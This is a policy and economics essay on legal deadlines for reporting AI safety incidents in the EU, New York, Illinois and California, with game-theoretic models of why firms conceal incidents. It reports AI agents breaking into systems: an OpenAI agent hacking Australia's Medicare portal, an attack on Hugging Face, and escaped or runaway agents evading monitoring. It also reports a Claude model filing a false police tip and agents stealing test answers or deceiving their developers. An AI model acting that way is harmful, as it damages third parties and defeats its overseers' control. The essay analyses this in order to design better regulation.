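Article 73 applies to high-risk systems such as hiring software, so its periods don't directly bind a developer of general-purpose models. The periods are also maximums. In the ordinary case, which allows up to 15 days, a provider must still report immediately once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Code of Practice uses the same periods and adds a five-day one for cybersecurity breaches.

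Under the code, the reporting clock starts when a developer knows that its own agent carried out an attack. This suits attacks by runaway agents fairly well, because a developer can't report an attack as its own before it knows that. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, for example, it didn't say whose agent it was. But a developer can delay the start of the clock by not checking whether its agents were responsible.

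Under the final text of New York's RAISE Act, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that there has been a critical safety incident or when it knows enough to reasonably believe so. Some summaries give only one of these starting points. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* counts from the developer's determination. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes a "reasonable belief" standard in its overview but gives both starting points in its detailed table. Some summaries may describe an earlier version of the act, since Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quoted wording that mentions only the determination four days after the governor first signed the act in December 2025.

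The final text doesn't specify which event starts the clock if the determination and the reasonable belief fall on different days. Read literally, it lets a developer comply by reporting within 72 hours of either one, so the lab in the example could wait until 11 February. The reasonable-belief clause would then matter only to a developer that never made a determination. On the other reading, the 72 hours start at whichever event comes first, and the lab's report is due on 17 January. The legislature's findings support this reading because they stress prompt information for public authorities, and a company could defeat that purpose by scheduling its meeting later. But a company that makes a determination will nearly always have had a reasonable belief already, so the determination clause would almost never affect the deadline.

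The earlier start seems the better reading, but a developer's lawyers could plausibly argue for the later one. The state's new AI office can issue rules under the act and could settle the question with a one-sentence rule. Until it does, a cautious developer will count the deadline from the point of reasonable belief.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids this problem by counting only from reasonable belief. The duty to report begins when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act postpones the published safety framework and the yearly outside audit to 2028, but its section on incident reports contains no later date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among several other duties in a long sentence that opens with "beginning January 1, 2028", so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly,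 that reporting also starts in 2028.

The 24-hour rule has a gap, although it looks like the strongest protection in all three laws. It applies only when a *critical safety incident* threatens to kill or seriously injure someone very soon. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened, so before the first injury the rule can apply only to the fourth category, deception. Suppose a developer learns on a Tuesday that thieves have copied its model and plan to use it to attack a hospital on Friday. Nobody has been killed or injured yet, so the theft is not a critical safety incident and the 24 hours don't start. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, and other laws may require it to.

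Pozza and colleagues point out that in New York, a developer that has filed an emergency notice must still report to the AI office within 72 hours.

The shortest deadline will mostly decide how companies that operate nationally handle reporting. California's 15-day deadline makes little difference to a developer that has to tell New York and Illinois within three days, but it may mean that California's officials hear last. New York's office may pass a report on to them sooner, but it doesn't have to.

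### Deadlines in cybersecurity and data protection

Other industries' deadlines are a useful comparison because most also cover digital incidents that a company has to investigate as they unfold.

| Rule | Who reports what | First report | Further reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations in the EU: breaches of personal data | 72 hours from becoming aware | Details may follow in phases | Applies since May 2018, with a proposal to allow 96 hours |
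| NIS2, the EU's network security directive | Essential and important services: significant incidents | 24 hours from becoming aware | Fuller notice at 72 hours, final report a month after that | EU countries had to adopt it by October 2024, and many were late |
| DORA | Financial firms: major IT incidents | 4 hours from classification, at most 24 from becoming aware | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, final report a month later | Applies since January 2025 |
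| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products: severe incidents and exploited flaws | 24 hours from becoming aware | Fuller notice at 72 hours, then a final report | Reporting duty since 11 September 2026 |
| CIRCIA, a US act of 2022 | Critical infrastructure operators: substantial cyber incidents | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours from paying a ransom | Updates when substantial new information appears | Binding only once the final rule takes effect, which CISA had postponed from October 2025 to May 2026 |
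| SEC Item 1.05 | US-listed companies: material cyber incidents, published to investors | 4 business days from the determination | Amendment for missing details | Applies since December 2023 |

The newer European rules all use staged reporting, with different information required at each stage. In the 24-hour warning under NIS2, the operator has to indicate little more than whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. At 72 hours, it adds a first assessment of the incident's severity. The likely root cause and the measures taken against it can wait for the final report, so an engineer can give a useful warning before knowing why the system failed.

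The American AI laws set a short deadline but don't require reports in stages. In New York, a developer files one report and "may" amend it if it learns more. So a lab could report on the third day that an agent had evaded monitoring for unknown reasons, find the reason in the fourth week, and never tell the state.

Even the single report is poorly suited to a deadline on the third day, because it must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. That requires a legal argument, which is difficult to make in cases of deception. A warning needs only what happened, when, and who might be at risk. New York's office could add a second stage without new legislation, because the act lets it consider extra requirements that include "post-critical safety incident information". It could then accept a rough explanation at first and ask for a proper one later. The GDPR works somewhat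 like this. An organisation that can't provide everything within 72 hours may send the rest in phases, and one that misses the deadline must give its reasons.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia provides real dates for testing these deadlines. The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

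Most of the timeline comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises them in Australian time. In American time, the break-in happened on 18 June.

| Date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in | 54 |
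| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator have been informed | 92 |

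Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) describes the notice to the Signals Directorate, relaying reporting by the Guardian.

American state laws probably didn't require a report of the incident, since nobody was injured. If one had, a 72-hour limit from discovery would have expired on 15 August, making OpenAI's email 26 days late. A 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, making it 14 days late. These figures are minimums, because the documents show only that OpenAI had written up the incident by 12 August, and the company may have discovered it earlier. If the limit had instead run from OpenAI's own determination, nobody outside the company could tell whether the email was late.

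No deadline of this kind would have shortened the 54 days before discovery, which made up about two thirds of the delay. OpenAI found the break-in during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face attack in July. With perfect compliance, a 72-hour rule would have moved the warning from day 83 to day 57, and a 15-day rule would have moved it to day 69.

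The portal remained vulnerable during the 29 days after discovery, since Services Australia was still able to confirm the flaw in mid-September. Anyone else who found the same weakness in that time could have used it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

The government then added to the delay. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours until the inbox's daily check. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the message arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed OpenAI for this delay as well as the original one, and called the choice of a public mailbox "unacceptable" in remarks quoted in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). He has a point, since a company that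 knows its agent has hacked a government ought to telephone someone. But a company meets a reporting deadline by sending its report, even if no official has read it. New York and Illinois both require their agencies to review developers' reports, but neither sets a time for doing so. A report filed at 6pm on a Friday could therefore meet the deadline and sit unread until Monday.

The American laws would also have sent a report about the Medicare portal to the wrong place, a state office in Albany or Springfield, with no duty to tell Services Australia.

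In a smaller incident of the same kind, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A shorter reporting deadline would have removed most of that delay if Anthropic noticed the tip within days, but little of it if Anthropic took seven weeks to notice the tip and one week to report it. A regulator would need the discovery date to tell which happened, and the state forms have a field only for the date of the incident.

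### For and against 72 hours

The main argument for a short deadline is that other people can often act on an early warning. Services Australia could have closed its portal in August, and other users of the software that failed to contain OpenAI's agents in July could have checked their own systems. In such cases, a report loses most of its value by the fifteenth day.

A short deadline also gives a company less time to decide how to present an incident. OpenAI had four weeks to consider how to tell Australia that its agent had hacked a government system, and it sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address meant for tips from the public. The email mentioned that an OpenAI model had used the flaw, but someone working through the inbox could still have taken it for another bug report. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended this, and a company can write a bland email in three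 days too. But an early report commits the company to an account of events before it finishes investigating, and an agency can compare that account with later ones.

First reports are often wrong. If OpenAI had described the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours, it might well have reported that one model broke in to steal test answers. An official relying on that account could have searched for one rogue agent and missed the hundreds of others that METR later found.

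This is a good reason to label early reports as provisional, but a weaker reason to delay them. The official would at least have known that agents had escaped. New York and Illinois also protect honest mistakes to some extent. Both forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A report made on the third day, based on the facts the company had then, should usually qualify.

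Critics of short deadlines also worry that reporting takes effort away from containment. A three-day clock that starts at 6pm on a Friday ends at 6pm on Monday and includes only one working day. The few engineers who understand the incident may still be trying to stop it that Monday, and lawyers who want to check every sentence of the report will interrupt them.

The burden grows when a company finds many incidents at once. Williams reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its misaligned agents. If each of 100 notices took a lawyer and an engineer two days each, at $2,000 per person per day, the total would be $800,000. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review that finds these incidents, so the notices would cost less than two days of that review. A company of this size can afford the notices, but a shortage of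 people who understand the incidents could be an obstacle, and smaller developers would feel it more.

Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had delayed in the Medicare case because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. This is a version of the argument against short deadlines, but he then abandoned it, saying that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". He had every reason to sound contrite, since the committee's chair had called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The concession is still significant because OpenAI had just tried the slower approach.

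### Where governments and companies have settled

New York kept its 72-hour limit instead of adopting California's 15 days, and Fisher Phillips describes the limit as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The state gave way to California's model on much else, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue. It also moved the receipt of developers' safety reports from the attorney general to the new office to align with California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois then copied New York's limit, so two of the three states now use 72 hours.

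In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to lengthen the GDPR's limit for reporting data breaches from 72 to 96 hours, and to require reports only of breaches likely to create a high risk for the people affected. For a breach discovered on a Friday evening, the extra day would double the working days available from one to two. The proposal is some evidence that companies find 72 hours difficult, but it doesn't show that the limit is wrong for AI. Data protection authorities receive many reports of routine mistakes such as misaddressed emails, and hearing about one of those a day later rarely matters. A day's delay matters more when an AI agent is still operating uncontrolled on someone's network.

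The White House AI task force has demanded immediate disclosure. This requirement needs a starting event, just as a deadline in hours does. Without one, a company can investigate for a month before deciding that it has an incident, and still meet the requirement by disclosing it right after that decision.

Australia hasn't chosen a deadline. After the Medicare break-in, its government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review told the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The headline of a Reuters story in the Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), overstates this recommendation. The government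 can accept it and still decide against mandatory reporting, although Information Age expects AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, but that commits them to little until the government decides how long the deadline is and what event starts it.

OpenAI set its own rules in the misalignment reporting framework it published six days after its email to Services Australia. A company can act faster than a legislature and cover events that the legal definitions leave out, which are most events, judging by 2026, but it can also change its rules when they become inconvenient.

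State law can make such a promise binding. California and New York both require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and both allow fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to follow it. If OpenAI put a fixed reporting period in its framework, starting from an event that outsiders could check, a state attorney general could sue it for missing the deadline.

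## The calculation a firm makes before it reports

Whether a $1 million fine changes what a developer does depends on what else it could lose. A developer that reports an escaped agent may lose an investor, a cloud partner or a lawsuit, and any of these could cost far more than the fine. If it keeps quiet, it may lose nothing, or it may lose even more a year later when a journalist finds out. A simple model of this choice needs four quantities:

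- C is what the firm loses in funding, partners and lawsuits when the incident becomes known
- p is the detection probability, the chance that an incident the firm hides becomes known anyway
- D is the extra loss if people learn that the firm hid it
- F is the fine for not reporting

A firm that reports loses C. A firm that hides the incident loses C + D + F with probability p, and otherwise nothing. If it cares only about the average loss, it reports when

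C < p(C + D + F)

which means that the fine has to satisfy

F > C(1 − p)/p − D

Take an incident with C = $200 million, p = 0.2 and D = $50 million. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Without a fine, hiding costs 0.2 × $250 million, or $50 million on average, which is $150 million less than reporting. The firm would pay the fine only one time in five, so the fine has to be five times that difference, $750 million. The answer is very sensitive to p:

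| Detection probability | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1,750 million |
| 0.2 | $750 million |
| 0.33 (one third) | $350 million |
| 0.5 | $150 million |
| 0.8 | None |

With New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first failure, the firm reports only if p exceeds 200/251, or about 0.8. The $3 million maximum for later failures lowers that threshold only to 0.79. These fines can still lead firms to report small incidents. If C were $200,000 and D were zero, a $1 million fine would make reporting the less expensive choice at any p above about 0.17.

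The fine also applies only if the law covers the incident. If the firm's lawyers think there is a one-in-three chance that a court would call the incident a critical safety incident, the fine has to be three times as large, or $2.25 billion in the main example.

### If the report stays secret

California and New York keep incident reports confidential, whereas the model so far has treated every report as public. Let q be the chance that the incident becomes public after the firm reports it, either through a leak or because someone finds it independently. The firm then reports if qC < p(C + D + F). With the same numbers and a $1 million fine, the right-hand side is $50.2 million, so reporting is cheaper as long as q is below about 0.25. The incident has a 20% chance of becoming public even if the firm doesn't report it, so reporting is cheaper if it raises that chance by less than about five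 percentage points.

In this example, a credible promise of secrecy is as effective as a $750 million fine. A confidential report can still hurt the firm, since Illinois sends it to the attorney general, and a regulator's questions might delay a launch. Secrecy also helps less when a victim needs the warning. Services Australia, for example, couldn't have fixed its Medicare portal without learning that something was wrong with it.

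### Waiting for the money

A firm can also report late. Suppose the lab discovers the incident four weeks before it closes a funding round. Once it has the money, the investors can't easily withdraw, so C falls from $200 million to $60 million. Assume that any report becomes public, that nobody else finds the incident during those four weeks, and that the fine is $1 million whether the firm reports late or never reports.

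| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Report on time | $200 million |
| Report after the round closes | $60 million + $1 million = $61 million |
| Never report | 0.2 × ($60 million + $50 million + $1 million) = $22.2 million |

Waiting saves the lab $140 million before any fine, so a deadline gives it a financial reason to report on time only if being late costs more than that. If the regulator can prove lateness only half the time, the fine has to exceed $280 million. A 10% chance that the incident comes out before the round closes would lower the necessary fine to about $121 million if the regulator could always prove lateness.

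The length of the deadline matters much more when the fine is large, because a small fine makes a 24-hour deadline as cheap to miss as a 15-day one. A lab whose funding round closes ten days after it discovers an incident could legally wait under California's 15-day rule and keep the $140 million. It could do the same under a rule that counts from the company's own determination, by postponing the meeting where it makes that determination until the round has closed. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes a related worry in data breach law, that firms may manipulate information about an incident to delay its disclosure.

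Heavy fines for lateness also discourage late firms from reporting at all. Suppose the lab has missed the deadline and the fine for lateness is $150 million. Reporting now costs $210 million in total, so the lab will report only if the fine for never reporting exceeds $940 million. If a law punishes late and missing reports equally, a firm that is already late has little reason to report. The fine for lateness has to be large enough to discourage waiting, but much smaller than the fine for concealment.

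### A discount for confessing

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) makes the standard economic case for self-reporting. It models a state that catches and punishes some harmful acts, then adds the option for people to report themselves. The state saves money because it doesn't have to detect the people who report. Those people also face less risk, because they accept a sure penalty instead of risking a larger one.

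Suppose a state fines polluters $100 million and catches one in five. A polluter that stays silent pays $20 million on average. If the state charges $19 million to anyone who confesses, polluters will confess, and pollution remains almost as expensive as before. Investigators can then spend their time on the firms that stayed silent. They have to keep looking, because the offer is attractive only while hiding is risky.

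This works because the state sets the penalties for both reporting and concealment. For an AI developer, most of the cost of reporting may come from investors and customers, who don't have to be more lenient with a firm that confesses. In the main example, the lab would still be $150 million better off hiding the incident even if the state waived every penalty for reporting. To change that, the state would have to raise the fine for concealment or reduce C, for instance by keeping the report confidential. The size of C can only be determined from how markets have reacted to past disclosures.

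### Why silence doesn't give a lab away

In theory, investors should punish silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed why firms should sometimes disclose bad news even when no law requires it. Ten labs, for example, might have hidden problems that would cost them $0, $10 million, $20 million and so on up to $90 million. If all ten say nothing, investors who can't tell them apart will mark each one down by the average, $45 million. The five labs with smaller problems gain by proving it. The average among the other five is now $70 million, so the labs at $50 million and $60 million disclose as well. This continues until only the worst lab is silent, and investors can infer that its problem is the largest.

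The argument assumes that disclosure is free and truthful, and that investors know each lab knows about its own problems. Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which gives two theories of why managers withhold information even when it has no commercial value to competitors. In one, managers can withhold information because outsiders can't tell whether they have any.

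Suppose ten more labs have the same range of problems but haven't discovered them, so they have nothing to disclose. If the four informed labs with the largest problems, $60 million to $90 million, also stay silent, the average problem among the 14 silent labs is about $54 million. The lab with a $50 million problem still discloses, but the one with a $60 million problem doesn't, and disclosure stops there. The lab with the $90 million problem saves about $36 million because it looks the same as a lab that hasn't discovered its problem.

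AI developers probably fit Dye's version better. OpenAI took at least several weeks to find out that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, so an outsider who heard nothing in July couldn't have inferred that the company was hiding something. An investor or regulator could infer more from a developer's silence if it knew how thoroughly the developer searches its logs. A developer that wants to keep the benefit of the doubt therefore has a reason to be vague about its monitoring.

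### The advantage of not looking

In the main example, a lab that never discovers the incident loses the least. It has nothing to report, so it can't be fined for hiding anything, and its average loss is p × C, or $40 million. A lab that knows about the incident and hides it loses $50.2 million with a $1 million fine. If the state raises the fine to $800 million, the lab that knows will report and lose $200 million. The larger fine therefore increases the disadvantage of discovering the incident from about $10 million to $160 million.

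*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified how monitoring employees for crimes can increase the fines a firm expects to pay. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates this with a firm whose employees commit five offences when nobody monitors them. The government detects each with probability 1/5, so the firm expects to pay one fine. Monitoring deters two of the offences, but it also leaves evidence that raises the detection probability to 1/2. The firm now expects to pay 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine doesn't help, because monitoring still increases the expected total by half.

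Different numbers can reverse the result. If monitoring cut the offences from five to two and raised the probability of detection only to 1/3, the firm would expect to pay two thirds of a fine and might monitor. It would still monitor too little, because preventing three offences would reduce its expected fines by only a third.

Monitoring doesn't deter an AI agent quite as it deters a broker who knows that the firm records his calls, but a lab that catches an agent misbehaving can still prevent later incidents by repairing the sandbox or retraining the model. The lab may look for misbehavior simply because a runaway agent could do more than $160 million in damage. The perverse incentive not to look is probably strongest for old logs, where the event is over and the main result of searching is a duty to report.

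Very harsh penalties may make under-reporting worse. Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties that threaten a firm's survival can discourage monitoring in professional firms such as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. A start-up that expects one bad report to end its funding could be discouraged from monitoring in a similar way.

Arlen and Kraakman propose making part of the penalty depend on whether the firm monitored. In their example, a firm that monitors properly escapes liability, and one that doesn't is fined twice what monitoring costs, so monitoring is cheaper. But a court has to know what proper monitoring is, and they expect this to be hardest where an industry has no standard technology. Monitoring AI agents fits that description. They think even a poorly specified duty would produce some monitoring, whereas fines for every offence may produce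 none.

### A model with audits

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015; journal version 2016) presents a formal model of when a duty to report data security breaches to an authority makes society better off. The model comes close to the AI case.

The model has two identical firms. Each chooses its security spending, x, measured as a multiple of the direct cost of a breach. The chance of a breach from its own weaknesses is 20^(−x), so a firm that spends nothing is certain to suffer one, and a firm that spends half that direct cost reduces the chance to about 22%.

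Breaches can also spread between firms, and the parameter γ measures the strength of this link from 0 to 1. If both firms spend half the cost of a breach and γ is 0.5, each firm's total risk rises to about 31%. A firm has an 80% chance of noticing a breach. If it does, it can report to the authority, which warns others and so weakens the link. If warnings reduced γ from 0.5 to 0.3, each firm's risk would fall to about 28%. The reporting firm pays a disclosure cost for publicity and paperwork, but the benefit goes to the other firm.

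The authority audits firms at random, with probability a. An audit finds every breach, and a firm with an unreported one pays the disclosure cost plus a sanction. Firms therefore report when

a ≥ disclosure cost / (disclosure cost + sanction)

This is the reporting inequality with D = 0 and the audit rate as p. Without audits, no sanction, however large, makes firms report. If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the authority has to audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme calculate that Germany, which had 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, would need more than 40,000 audits per period. A higher sanction would allow fewer audits, but auditors can't distinguish a firm that concealed a breach from one that missed it, so careless and unlucky firms would pay too.

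The authority then has to choose between auditing just enough to make firms report and not auditing at all. Laube and Böhme find that auditing at that level helps society only when breaches spread easily, disclosure costs firms little, firms detect most of their breaches and the authority makes good use of what it learns. They call reporting laws questionable until someone shows that authorities can make good use of the information.

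Their conclusion may be a little too pessimistic. The model counts fines as a loss to society, although the state receives the money. It also assumes that only an auditor can discover a hidden breach, but outsiders revealed several of the 2026 AI incidents. And there are far fewer frontier developers than German companies, so a regulator overseeing ten labs would need only five audits to reach a 50% audit rate.

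But each of those audits would be enormous. An auditor of OpenAI would have to search the same data as the company's own review, and could still miss something. Fines as low as New York's would also require almost constant auditing. With C at $200 million and a fine of $1 million, the necessary audit rate is 99.5%.

In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) conclude that mandatory reporting can make firms spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Arlen's seemingly opposite result applies to different rules. Firms have a strong reason to look for breaches when an audit leads to punishment for the ones they missed. Under the Illinois deadline, a firm faces little penalty for failing to detect an incident, so Arlen's worry seems more relevant there.

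### How likely is discovery?

Nobody has measured p for AI incidents. Public incident databases can't supply it because they capture only a fraction of AI harms and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, favour dramatic events reported in English.

The best estimate for a comparable kind of secret comes from research on corporate fraud. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the fall of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, as a natural experiment. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to be suspicious, as did journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). Dyck and colleagues compared how often older frauds came to light at these companies and at others.

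Suppose, to use invented rates, that fraud surfaced at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies. If both groups had been equally dishonest, normal scrutiny would have caught at most a third of the fraud, and possibly less, because even the intense scrutiny of Andersen's former clients may have missed some. Earlier studies that Dyck and colleagues cite support the assumption of equal dishonesty, since they found no more accounting corrections among Andersen's clients than among similar companies.

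The estimated detection probability is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. In the main example, that interval would put the necessary fine between about $194 million and $583 million.

There are good reasons to doubt that the figure applies to AI. Dyck and colleagues studied listed companies with more than $750 million in assets. These companies have yearly audits, and lawyers search their accounts for false statements whenever the share price drops sharply. A private lab has no share price for those lawyers to watch, and an agent's misbehaviour may leave no trace in the lab's accounts.

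Other incidents may be easier to discover than fraud. An agent that enters another organisation's computers leaves traces there, which is how Hugging Face could announce the break-in to its systems before OpenAI did. But a victim may not notice the intrusion, as happened with the Medicare portal.

If an agent deceives its developer entirely inside the developer's own systems, the only evidence is in those systems. Unless an employee talks, the probability of detection, p, may be close to zero. The fines therefore do least to deter firms from concealing deception, which is the only reportable category that doesn't require harm and the one where the state most depends on the developer to report.

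### Who inside the firm decides

Individual employees make a company's reporting decisions, and their gains and losses can differ from the company's. Suppose a manager will receive a $3 million bonus if a model launches next month, and reporting an incident would delay the launch. If she stays silent and the incident comes out, she must repay the bonus and loses a job worth $5 million to her. At p = 0.2, silence costs her $1.6 million on average, which is less than the $3 million she would lose by reporting, so she stays silent. A fine of $800 million would make reporting the better choice for the company, but she wouldn't pay it. She may also have changed employers by the time anyone finds out. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that certain corporate crimes are more common where firms judge staff mainly on short-run profits.

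Shares give ordinary employees a stake in the decision too. An engineer who owns 0.01% of the lab loses $20,000 if C is $200 million, which is a reason not to press for a report or call a journalist. If enough employees stay quiet for this reason, p falls. Employees who can sell their shares next month mostly gain from delay, but those who have to hold them for years would also bear part of D and F if a concealment came out later, so they have some reason to prevent it.

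Lawyers can reduce p by limiting what people write down. Arlen and Kraakman point out that prosecutors can demand the records a firm creates by monitoring itself, and that a US company can't refuse by invoking the right against self-incrimination. In the case of the securities firm Princeton Newport, the government used the firm's own trading records and taped telephone calls. A cautious lawyer might therefore ask engineers to discuss a strange log entry by phone instead of opening a ticket. That makes a fine less likely, and it also leaves no record of when the company had enough information to start the reporting clock.

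### Where the model fails

Some firms report late because they can't yet fill in the form, not because of any calculation. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, lists among the causes of delay the gap between what forensic investigators produce and what the legal form requires. A larger fine does little to make these firms report sooner.

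The model also assumes that the firm knows p and D. In practice, someone has to guess them, and that person may be the manager who wants to launch soon.

A more awkward problem for the model is that firms sometimes disclose more than it predicts. Australia had no law requiring OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in, so F was zero, and p was apparently low. The model therefore predicts that OpenAI would keep quiet, but it sent the email. OpenAI has also told many other organisations about incidents involving its agents, and has published cases of misalignment that no law clearly required it to publish.

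One explanation is that reporting has benefits missing from the model. A company may gain trust, or influence over a law a government is about to write. Its staff may also think victims have a right to know. If these benefits are worth B, the firm reports when C − B < p(C + D + F), but B is even harder to measure than p.

C may also have fallen. The third lab to admit that its agents broke into another company attracts less attention than the first, which could have made disclosure easier for Google in September than it would have been in June.

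Self-interest alone could also explain the disclosure, because a company with many incidents can't treat each one separately. Suppose it has 100 secrets, each with an independent 5% chance of coming out. Each one looks safe to hide on its own, but the chance that at least one comes out is 99.4%, and the investigation that follows may uncover the rest. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had outside researchers looking for such incidents and a large internal review that many employees knew about. Telling the victims could have been the least damaging option for the company even if nobody there cared about them.

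## Do investors and partners punish disclosure?

Fear of losing investors or customers is a good reason for a developer to hide an incident only if they would leave, or pay less, once they heard about it. Most of the evidence comes from listed companies that suffered cyberattacks, because a share price gives a daily measure of what investors think. In event studies, researchers estimate how a share price would have moved without the news, usually from how it normally moves with the market, and attribute any difference from the actual movement to the news. If a retailer's shares normally track the market but fall 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal movement is −3%, or a loss of $300 million for a retailer worth $10 billion.

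### Attacks that companies hid

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they hid until someone else found out. The sample has 276 attacks on 156 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2015. An attack counted as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. Many companies eventually reveal when they first learned of an attack, which let the researchers tell concealment from ignorance. In a third group, outsiders discovered the attack and the company dismissed it as immaterial.

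| Type of attack | Number | Abnormal return after 3 trading days | After 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then discovered | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls for withheld attacks are statistically distinguishable from zero. The two-day cutoff may include companies that were still investigating, but the 30-day fall grew to 4.83% when Amir and colleagues counted only attacks that companies had kept quiet for at least 14 days.

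The two groups of companies probably hadn't suffered similar attacks, so the losses of 0.7% after disclosure and 3.6% after getting caught aren't directly comparable. If the attacks had been similar, hiding one would pay only when the chance of detection was below about 20%. On a ten-point severity index, the withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and the disclosed ones 4.32. The companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, although only 32 companies across the two groups gave an estimate and the gap could be due to chance. The companies that hid attacks were also smaller, had fewer analysts following them and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls.

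Amir and colleagues conclude that managers disclose the mild attacks and withhold the severe ones. This is what Dye's theory of disclosure predicts.

They also estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already see a 40% chance that one has happened. In Dye's model, investors mark down a silent company by the chance that it is hiding something multiplied by the average hidden loss, and a manager discloses only losses smaller than that markdown. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest one a manager will disclose, their 0.72% average implies a maximum of 1.44%. Dividing that by the 3.56% average for hidden attacks gives 40%.

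The 40% figure is rough because it depends on a 0.72% fall in share prices that might really be zero. The same formula gives 69% when the companies' damage estimates replace share prices. Without the assumption of an even spread, the figure is only known to be at least 20%. The evidence that companies hide their worst attacks is stronger than the evidence on the exact point at which they stop hiding them.

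### Whether hiding costs extra

The severity of the attack, its concealment, or both could have caused the 3.56% fall. Amir and colleagues tried several ways to separate the two effects, but got conflicting results.

Among the 38 attacks with a damage estimate, concealment was still associated with an extra fall in share price of about 2.3% over three days after the effect of the damage was subtracted. The evidence for this was weak, and over 30 days the extra fall could not be distinguished from zero. Across all 276 attacks, with controls for severity and company characteristics, withheld attacks were followed by clearly worse returns than immaterial ones over both periods.

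The other test uses differences in state law. Companies incorporated in states that require them to notify the attorney general of certain breaches hid 11.8% of their attacks, compared with 19.0% elsewhere. A legal duty should affect whether a company discloses an attack but not how bad the attack is, so the comparison could isolate the effect of hiding. With this method, the penalty for hiding disappeared, and hiding appeared to raise the share price over three days.

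This last test deserves little weight. It rests on 51 attacks in the states with strict rules, and companies hid only six of them. The estimated effect is strongly positive over three days but negative over 30. State breach laws also depend mostly on where the affected customers live, so a company's place of incorporation is a poor guide to its duties. The study does not establish whether investors punish concealment itself.

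Managers may have their own reasons to delay. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade on information about attacks they were withholding, but less so where state law clearly required a report than where it left room for judgement. The deception category in the state AI laws also leaves room for judgement, so it may be less effective.

### Larger and newer studies

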